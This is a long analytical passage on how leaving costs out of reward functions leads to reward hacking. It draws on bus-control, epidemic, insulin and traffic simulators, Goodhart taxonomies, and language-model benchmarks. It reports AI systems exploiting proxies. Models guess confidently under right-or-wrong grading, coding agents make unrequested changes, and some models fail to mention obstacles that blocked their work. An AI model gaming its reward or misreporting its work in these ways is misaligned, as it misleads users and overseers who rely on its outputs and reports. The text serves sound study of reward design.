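At first the agent uses up the spare resource, which harms nothing. It then starts moving resource from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, and utility still rises for a while because revenue and engagement were low. An attribute's sensitivity in this example is 1 divided by twice its value, so at the start a unit of resource raises utility three times as much when used on revenue as on diversity. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its peak. When revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, a unit of resource would raise utility seven times as much on diversity as on revenue, but the agent keeps moving resource away from diversity. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

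An agent that started with all four attributes at 5 would do harm from its first step. From the starting point in the table, a proxy containing any other pair of attributes would also lead to a final utility of 14.14, below the initial 16.

In the example, utility rises and then falls, but it cannot fall without limit. No state that satisfies the constraint has a utility below −20, whatever the floor, because a large negative number has a large square. Pushing an attribute far below zero therefore uses up the resource instead of freeing it. The theorems assume a constraint without this property.

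### Why the harm can come late

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the same rise and fall can occur in reinforcement learning generally. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which total reward increases fastest.

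If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy also raises the true reward at first. When it reaches a face, it slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy most. That direction may lower the true reward, and so may the new direction it takes at each later face. In the recommender example, the boundary is curved instead of flat. The agent raises utility until it reaches the limit on resources, and utility starts to decline as the agent follows the curve of that limit.

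Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated problems, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each run they drew a true reward at random, created ten proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This shows that a wrong proxy often causes no decline, even under strong optimisation. The percentage does not estimate how often a forgotten cost causes trouble in practice, because people don't choose rewards at random.

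A designer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can use the geometry to stop the optimisation early. The agent stops when the proxy rises too slowly, relative to how far the policy moves, to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. In the simulations this prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues also warn that stopping early may not help at all if the true angle is larger than the designer's estimate. Someone who has forgotten a cost will probably underestimate the angle, because they will think the proxy is closer to the true objective than it is.

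Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about very capable agents. They consider fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes, in environments where most outcomes are far worse than the present situation. An agent that acts at random is rarely competent enough to bring about one of those outcomes. A highly capable agent can reach whatever outcome scores best, and under their conditions that outcome is likely to be disastrous unless the designer has supplied an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good results, much as stopping the recommender at a proxy score of 10 would have done. Marklund and colleagues also note that most reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, have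 been harmless.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of factory workers who are paid for each item they make and so have little reason to look after the machines they share. Their pay leaves out the cost of wear on the machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may likewise neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

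In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees imperfect measures of some of them and sets a rate of pay for each measure, plus a fixed wage. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best rate of pay for the first depends on

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on the first and second tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much the worker's cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much the cost of further effort on the second task rises with effort on that same task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the effort the worker withdraws from the second task for each unit added to the first. The rest of the formula only reduces the rate because the worker dislikes uncertain pay.

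When the two tasks compete for effort, the employer should pay less for the measured one, and perhaps nothing. When effort on one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative), the employer should pay more for the measured one. In one of the paper's examples, a builder remodels a home, and the employer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those two qualities, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

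This solution does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A lower bonus changes a worker's behaviour because the worker also has other motives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. If a bus agent is rewarded only for even headways, halving that reward does not change the best policy, and reducing it to zero leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. Weakening one term can change the best policy only if the reward also contains a competing term.

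Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI by giving the agent a fixed budget of effort and assuming that training has partly taught it what the designer wants. A parameter λ, between zero and one, measures how far the agent follows its evaluation instead. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses.

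The proof establishes the direction of the error but not its size, which depends on the case. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the evaluation covers only one of them and gives it the correct weight, and λ is 0.5. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality instead of 50%, and the designer loses about 5% of the achievable value. If λ is 0.9, the loss is about 23%.

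Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the designer has to check both each tool and how the tools work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. The harm need not grow as fast as the number of unchecked combinations, since many of them might hardly matter.

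### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and measurement error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before.
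- Causal: someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that changes its relationship to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the breakdown.

An omitted cost can fall under more than one of these headings. Records from a line where nobody holds buses contain no information about the cost of holding them, so a designer who relies on those records may conclude that even headways always mean shorter trips. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency" and treat it as extremal, because a simplified measure works in the range where people observed it and fails outside that range. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

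The causal description explains more about the bus, since the agent changes the holding time rather than just picking out buses that happen to be well spaced. Holding time affects both the headways and the length of the trip. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a close match under the adversarial heading. They call it a "normal cobra effect", after a story that people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In it, a designer rewards an agent for a measure, and the agent raises the measure through some factor that was constant or unobserved when the designer chose it. The bus agent does this with holding time, although "adversarial" is misleading for a program with no aim except its reward.

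In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts, and that frequent large differences favour the strong form. In the one-choice model, the measure and the goal differ by the missing cost, ch, which keeps growing with the intervention, and optimising past the best point does harm.

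Keeping headways even is also only a means to shorter trips, and rewarding a means can cause trouble even when the reward also includes the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one. The final goal gives a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a long period with little reward. Even a small reward for the intermediate goal can then make staying there the better policy on average.

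### Whether an incomplete reward can be safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can optimise a proxy without risking a lower true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that raises the proxy cannot lower the true reward.

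In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that covers only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the reward includes. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the other two. As a rough rule, a designer can leave things out if together they matter less than any one thing the reward includes.

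That safety disappears if the robot can choose at random, because the two-room reward can then rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning the attic half the time and never cleaning the kitchen scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time scores only 0.4 but is worth 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even over a small range, some change in policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that give every policy the same score. The geometry that Karwowski and colleagues use shows why. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on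 the proxy does not prevent this, because they still leave room for such a change.

However, if the agent has a finite list of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same state, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't trivial (Theorem 2). Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually turning the true reward's direction until two policies tie, and stopping before any pair changes order. Their third theorem gives a test for whether a proxy can ignore some differences between policies without reversing any of the others or creating new ones. These results don't make a particular omission safe, so a designer still has to check whether the reward that leaves out riding time is unhackable.

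The definition is also so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if no agent would find any of the misranked policies in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition that Laidlaw and others proposed in 2024. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts one as hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than that policy does. If the reference policy is no intervention, optimising the proxy in the one-choice model gives a lower true reward than the reference when c exceeds a/2.

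### When leaving out a cost does no harm

A cost that does not depend on the agent's actions can be left out of the reward. If a bus company pays its drivers for a fixed shift however long the buses wait, subtracting their wages lowers the value of every holding policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If long holds lead to overtime, wages depend on the policy, and leaving them out can change which policy is best.

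Omission is also harmless when the cost moves with something the reward already includes. If crowding falls in exact proportion to waiting, adding a crowding term would only multiply the benefit of holding by a constant. A cost that rises in proportion to the benefit is also safe to leave out if it stays smaller than the benefit. If it is larger, every increase in the reward makes the true outcome worse. The relationship has to hold for every policy the agent might adopt, which past records can't guarantee.

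Limits on the agent's actions can have the same effect if they bind before the missing cost matters. In the bus example with five people on board, the best hold is 105 seconds, but the agent would choose 120. Under a 90-second limit, both an agent that counts riding time and one that ignores it hold the bus for 90 seconds. With thirty people on board, the best hold is 30 seconds, so the limit reduces the damage without removing it.

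These conditions concern the agent's final policy, but a faulty reward can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how this happens with policy gradient methods, which train an agent by making well-rewarded outputs more likely. Training can stall around a poor output that starts out more likely than the best one and earns more than the current average reward. This can happen even when the proxy correctly gives the best output the highest reward.

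## What happened when costs were left out of other rewards

In a simulator, researchers can train an agent on one reward and then score it on the true reward, which it never received. Pan and colleagues did this with nine faulty rewards, two of which left out a cost entirely. Both omissions led to worse results on the true reward. People now also attribute some habits of language models to omitted costs, but the evidence is weaker because outsiders seldom know what reward a company used.

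### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The four simulators cover road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. For each faulty reward, Pan and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. The last two columns of the table show whether the true reward fell, and whether it fell suddenly as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

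| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Poor measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
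| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting replaces points | Poor measure | No | No |
| Insulin | No treatment cost | Omission | Yes | No |

The behavior of agents rewarded for average speed changed abruptly with network size. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

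The Riverraid reward for surviving with little shooting ignored the game's score, but the score still rose with network size. Larger networks flew the plane better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points.

### An epidemic policy without politics

The epidemic simulator models a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward includes health and economic costs, and the true reward adds political cost.

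Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which earns a high proxy reward. It also imposed strict rules when there were few visible signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues warn could cause public unrest. One of the researchers rated 6 of 13 epidemic policies as problematic based on the policies' true reward.

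The larger networks acted too early by the standard of the true reward, but their restrictions were not heavy on average. Someone who thinks the public should accept early restrictions to avoid an outbreak might prefer their policy, which makes this case a little different from holding a bus too long. Whether the policy is worse depends on how much weight the true reward gives to political cost, and that weight can't be worked out from an epidemic simulator.

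### An insulin policy without a bill

Every five minutes, the agent in the diabetes simulator receives the last four hours of blood-sugar readings and insulin doses, then chooses how much insulin to give. Its reward depends only on the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues evaluate it from the point of view of a patient with little money, whose true objective is to keep down the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. The reward accounts for hospital visits indirectly, because a patient at lower risk should need fewer of them, but it leaves out the cost of insulin.

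Larger networks reduced the health risk further by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the patient loses money if an agent uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. An agent that gives ten extra units a day would have to prevent a visit about every 14 months to break even. The larger networks prevented too few visits to offset the price of the extra insulin, so their treatment cost more overall.

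The only cost the calculation includes for a dangerous episode is the hospital visit. A patient who would pay much more than that to avoid an episode might still choose the larger network's treatment.

Pan and colleagues also mention a simpler omission, from 2020 work by Baker and others. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek with no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

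### Is omission worse than misweighting?

Both omissions in the table lowered the true reward, but only one of the four misweighted rewards did. A difference is reasonable to expect, because even a small penalty gives an agent some reason to stop, which it lacks when the penalty is missing.

Nine cases are too few to establish this, however. Of the six rewards with an omission or a wrong weight, three failed. If failure had nothing to do with the kind of fault, there would still be a one in five chance that both omissions were among the three failures. Pan and colleagues also designed the faults themselves, and the results might have been different with other weights. For example, a penalty set at 1% of its proper value would probably have much the same effect as no penalty.

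Even the count of one in four is uncertain. In the table, the Riverraid reward that undervalues smooth movement does no harm, but elsewhere in the paper Pan and colleagues report that longer training on a reward with this fault first raised the true reward and then lowered it. These results could both be right if the table records only the effect of network size. However, Pan and colleagues also describe the true reward differently in the two places, once as scoring points and once as staying alive. If the decline from longer training counts as a failure, two of the four misweighted rewards failed, and both omissions would be among the failures by chance two times in five.

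The traffic results raise a similar doubt. In a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers rated policies trained on misweighted rewards for two road layouts. The researcher rated 7 of 10 policies "problematic" on one layout and 9 of 12 on the other, although the table lists only one harmful misweighting in traffic. The mismatch may arise because the ratings compare policies with one another, and a policy can be worse than the others without any general decline.

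### Larger, longer-trained and more precise agents

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Under the harmful rewards, larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of the five cases the change was sudden, so a designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning.

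They tried three other ways of making agents more capable, each in one simulator. Longer training produced the rise and fall in Riverraid. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps allow finer control, but they lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulator, they increased the amount of testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward again changed little, and the true reward fell slightly.

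The traffic and epidemic results don't fit the idea that capable agents do harm by scoring higher on the proxy, because the proxy score hardly changed. The missing cost could explain the epidemic result instead. Many policies can earn the same proxy reward at different political costs, and the agent has no reason to prefer those with lower costs. Better information may have led it to a policy with the same score but a higher political cost. The fall was so small, though, that this is only a possibility.

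A designer who checked whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent 30 times and found a positive correlation in all but one of the settings they tested. The two rewards can be correlated even when the policy is bad. For example, if an agent incurs a high political cost in every run, the runs with the fewest infections can still score best on both rewards.

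### Later experiments in the same simulators

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of the four simulators. They trained one set of agents on a proxy and another on the true reward, then compared both with a base policy meant to represent reasonable practice. In the epidemic simulator, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and those governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

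The table gives the true reward for each, which for the trained agents is the median of five training runs. Higher numbers are better, but each row has its own scale.

| Simulator and proxy | Trained on proxy | Base policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic: no political cost | −29.57 | −12.26 | −2.65 |
| Traffic: average speed replaces commuting time (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −0.93 |
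| Insulin: cheap insulin comes before health (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −43.4 |

The epidemic row is the clearest evidence from these simulators that an omission itself caused the harm. Pan and colleagues mainly compared agents of different sizes that all had the same faulty reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared different rewards in the same simulator. They started from an imitation of the base policy. Training on the proxy reward made it 17 points worse, while training on the true reward, which includes political cost, made it almost 10 points better.

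These results show what an omission can do under strong optimisation, but they are less useful as a guide to how often such effects occur. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test a remedy for reward hacking, so they adjusted the training settings to make sure that agents optimised the proxy properly and that reward hacking occurred.

Their insulin experiment reverses the one by Pan and colleagues, in which the true reward counted the price of insulin and the proxy left it out. Here the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. Agents trained on this proxy let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. The two experiments use much the same simulator, but the researchers chose different true objectives.

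Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the correlation between proxy and true reward broke down after training on the proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly found that it weakened but stayed positive. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation using rewards for individual states and actions, while Pan and colleagues used total rewards for whole runs.

Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where optimising for watch time harmed user satisfaction. Watch time is easier to measure than users' well-being. It is hard to tell how much of such harm comes from the missing term unless someone trains the same system on both objectives, and few systems in everyday use allow a comparison like the one for the epidemic.

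### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

Language models sometimes state false things with confidence, an error known as hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that it persists partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This scoring leaves out the harm that a confident error does to someone who believes it.

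Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. A model that guesses 365 people's birthdays at random can expect to earn one point, and it loses no points for the 364 wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

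A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise respond "I don't know." The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 0.9.

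If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, the penalty can determine which one scores higher. Suppose one admits ignorance on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesser wins by 64 to 60. With a one-point penalty per wrong answer, its 36 errors reduce its score to 28, while the other model still has 60.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. A language model grades four of the ten and may occasionally accept a wrong answer, which slightly raises the average score for bluffing.

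The calculation proves which answers earn the most points, including for models that can search the web, but it doesn't measure how much this incentive affects real models. Because a benchmark is not itself a reward, the argument also depends on developers training or selecting their models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues make a plausible case for this, but they rely on analysis and a survey of benchmarks and did not train a model with and without the penalty.

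Kalai and colleagues also describe a cause of hallucination unrelated to grading. A language model first learns by imitating a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will give false answers on at least a fifth of birthday facts after this first stage. The missing penalty might explain why such errors survive later training, but not how they arose. The researchers do cite studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

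### How often recent models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the correct answer. The table combines its results from September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), all for high or maximum effort settings.

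| Model | Developer | Month of report (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |

A model can evidently be capable without a high guessing rate. The rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. The later rise to 59% is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions and added others in October.

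The rate is also different from the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest answers 12% of the questions wrongly, and so does a model that knows 40% and guesses wrongly on 20% of the rest.

These figures fit the argument about grading, since some models guess far more readily than others. But they come from finished models that also differ in training data, size and much else, and Artificial Analysis does not compare the rewards used to train them. A developer may have lowered its model's rate by penalising errors or in some other way.

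Artificial Analysis now counts guessing in its overall index, where accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses has a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows half the answers, guesses at the rest and gets a tenth of those guesses right. The guesses raise its accuracy by five percentage points, which adds half a point to the index. If the score for avoiding guesses is 100% minus the guessing rate, the same guesses take five points off the index.

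### Longer reasoning for the same reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct leaves out the costs of that reasoning, including computing power and the user's time. Developers measure the length of the reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In an invented example, a model has an 80% chance of being right after 5,000 tokens, 86% after 10,000, 88% after 20,000 and 88.5% after 40,000. A reward for correct answers alone favours using 40,000 tokens. If saving 10,000 tokens is worth one percentage point of accuracy to the user, the best choice is 20,000, because the next 20,000 tokens add only half a point of accuracy and saving them is worth two.

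DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model it released in January 2025, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, but no penalty for length. During training, the model's typical answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Its accuracy also improved, so much of the extra reasoning may have been worthwhile. The growth alone doesn't show that the answers became longer than a designer would have wanted.

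DeepSeek's training method may also have contributed. It averages the training signal for each answer over its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty than in a short one. This can favour longer wrong answers even when the extra text doesn't help. Adding a length penalty to the reward would counteract this effect, but the lack of one would not be its only cause.

Current models that perform equally well can differ widely in output length. Artificial Analysis found that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task on the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon also matched Astra's score, using 62,000 tokens.

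More tokens don't always mean a larger bill. Argon wrote more than twice as much as Astra but cost less per task, $1.99 against $3.26, because its price was discounted. At its standard price it would cost $3.98. A designer who wants the reward to penalize resource use therefore has to decide whether to penalize text, money or time.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a missing length cost, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Outputs are also not always getting longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results with fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. But shorter answers can be less complete. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test that involves answering questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to leave out key facts. A reward that favours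 short answers and undervalues complete ones could cause this, but the test results don't show that it did.

### Changes nobody asked for

Companies also train language models as agents that carry out whole tasks, such as repairing software. The evidence that leaving a cost out of the reward leads these agents to make unrequested changes is weaker than the evidence about guessing or length.

SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, accepts a software repair if it passes automated tests. Suppose a user asks for a fix to one function. One agent changes three lines, and another makes the same changes but also renames several files and rewrites some settings. If both versions pass the tests, both receive full marks, although the second leaves the user with more changes to check and perhaps undo.

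The missing cost explains why the reward doesn't discourage the extra changes, but it doesn't explain why the agent makes them. A bus agent holds buses because holding evens out the headways, and a model guesses because some guesses are right. Renaming a file usually earns nothing, so it must have another cause, such as a habit learned from the training text or past cases where broad changes happened to make a failing test pass.

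A grader may also favour work that looks thorough. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and says that "mission creep" is common as a result. This is a commentator's judgement, with no count of how often it happens. If this is correct, part of the problem is a grader that rewards extra work, and a small penalty for unrequested changes might not outweigh that reward.

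OpenAI reports that in its own tests of simulated workplace tasks, the GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A reward for work that appears finished could encourage this omission if it didn't penalize incomplete reporting. But the tests only compare models, so they don't show which part of the training caused the differences. Improper actions also include more than changes the user didn't request.

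Some newer benchmarks account for unwanted changes, at least indirectly. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in October 2026, grades an agent's change on whether the people who maintain the software would accept it. They could reject a working repair because it included unwanted edits, but also because it was badly written or hard to maintain, so a low score alone doesn't show that an agent did more than the user asked.

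## Why designers leave costs out and how to find the gap

Contracts have gaps for many of the same reasons that rewards do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract has no clause for a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten.

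Nobody can think of every situation, and working through more of them takes time and money, so at some point people stop. Just as a contract can't usefully include a condition that no court could verify, a reward can't include something that no known method can learn from. People also leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

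If the pea buyer and seller end up in court, a judge can use law and custom to fill the gap in their contract. A bus agent has no judge to do this, so a missing cost counts as zero. Even if some gaps are unavoidable, others may be easy to fix. A designer who notices that riding time is missing can often add it to the reward.

### Costs that arrive late or go unrecorded

Travel time is known only when a passenger gets off, which is one reason designers reward headways instead. Driving has a similar problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reaches its destination, which may happen hours after the decisions that mattered. This tempts designers to reward behaviour along the way, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

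A reward can penalize some delayed costs as they build up. In *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) count the people waiting and riding at each moment and penalize each second that each person spends doing so. The penalty for a one-minute hold with thirty people on board reaches 1,800 passenger-seconds by the time the bus leaves, even if nobody has got off.

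This method needs passenger counts, which operators often lack in real time. The Chicago agent trained in a simulator, so its reward could use exact passenger journeys, but the agent had to estimate the number of people on board from past averages and the current headway. The GPS logs that Shen and colleagues used contain no passenger data. Their reward penalizes a hold by its length, so a one-minute hold gets the same penalty with five people on board as with sixty.

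Costs can also fall on people outside the vehicle. Knox and colleagues list cyclists, nearby residents and the wider public among those affected by how a car drives. The car's sensors reveal little about the pollution those residents breathe.

### Costs that are hard to measure or seem to take care of themselves

Some costs are hard to put a number on. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how many miles they cover per "disengagement", which occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over. The figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious an accident the driver prevented. A cautious driver who takes over more often can worsen the figure while reducing collisions. Knox and colleagues note that such measures cover only distance and a count of bad events, leaving out most of what matters in driving.

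Designers may also expect that a good result on one measure will improve the others. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* treats the schedule as the core determinant of service quality. Its reward is highest when a bus's gaps to the buses ahead and behind both match the scheduled headway, no matter how long the bus waited.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal account of this kind of mistake. In its model, a designer has expectations about how often the agent should be in certain states. For example, the designer might expect a bus to spend less than a tenth of its time on long holds. The designer then writes a reward that they believe will produce this behaviour.

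They call a reward "human-sufficient" if, given how the designer believes the world works, every policy the designer thinks the agent might choose would meet the designer's expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the agent's actual environment fails an expectation. For example, a designer who expects buses to need only an occasional short hold could reasonably think a headway-only reward is enough. But on a street where traffic keeps disrupting the gaps between buses, the best policy under that reward might hold buses at almost every stop.

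Sometimes a designer can't correct the reward without correcting the belief behind it. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the designer confuses the two switches, any reward that looks right to the designer sends the agent to the unsafe state. This example proves their first theorem, that sometimes no reward can both satisfy the designer and produce the expected behaviour.

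The bus case is less severe because a penalty for holding is acceptable under both the conditions the designer mistakenly assumes and the real ones. The designer doesn't see the need for it. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that infers from the reward what the designer probably expected, then asks the designer questions.

### What recent bus rewards include

The table shows which terms appear in six rewards for learned bus controllers. "No" means the reward leaves the item out. The entries come from the reward equations, except those for Rodriguez and colleagues, who describe their reward in words.

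| Reward | Even spacing | Schedule | Holding | Waiting | Riding | Unfinished trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) | Yes | Scheduled headway | No | No | No | No |
| Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dong and Gayah (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
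| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shen and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Not every "No" is a fault. Even spacing matters mainly because it affects passengers, so a reward that directly counts their waiting and riding may not need a term for spacing. For the same reason, such a reward doesn't need a separate penalty for holding.

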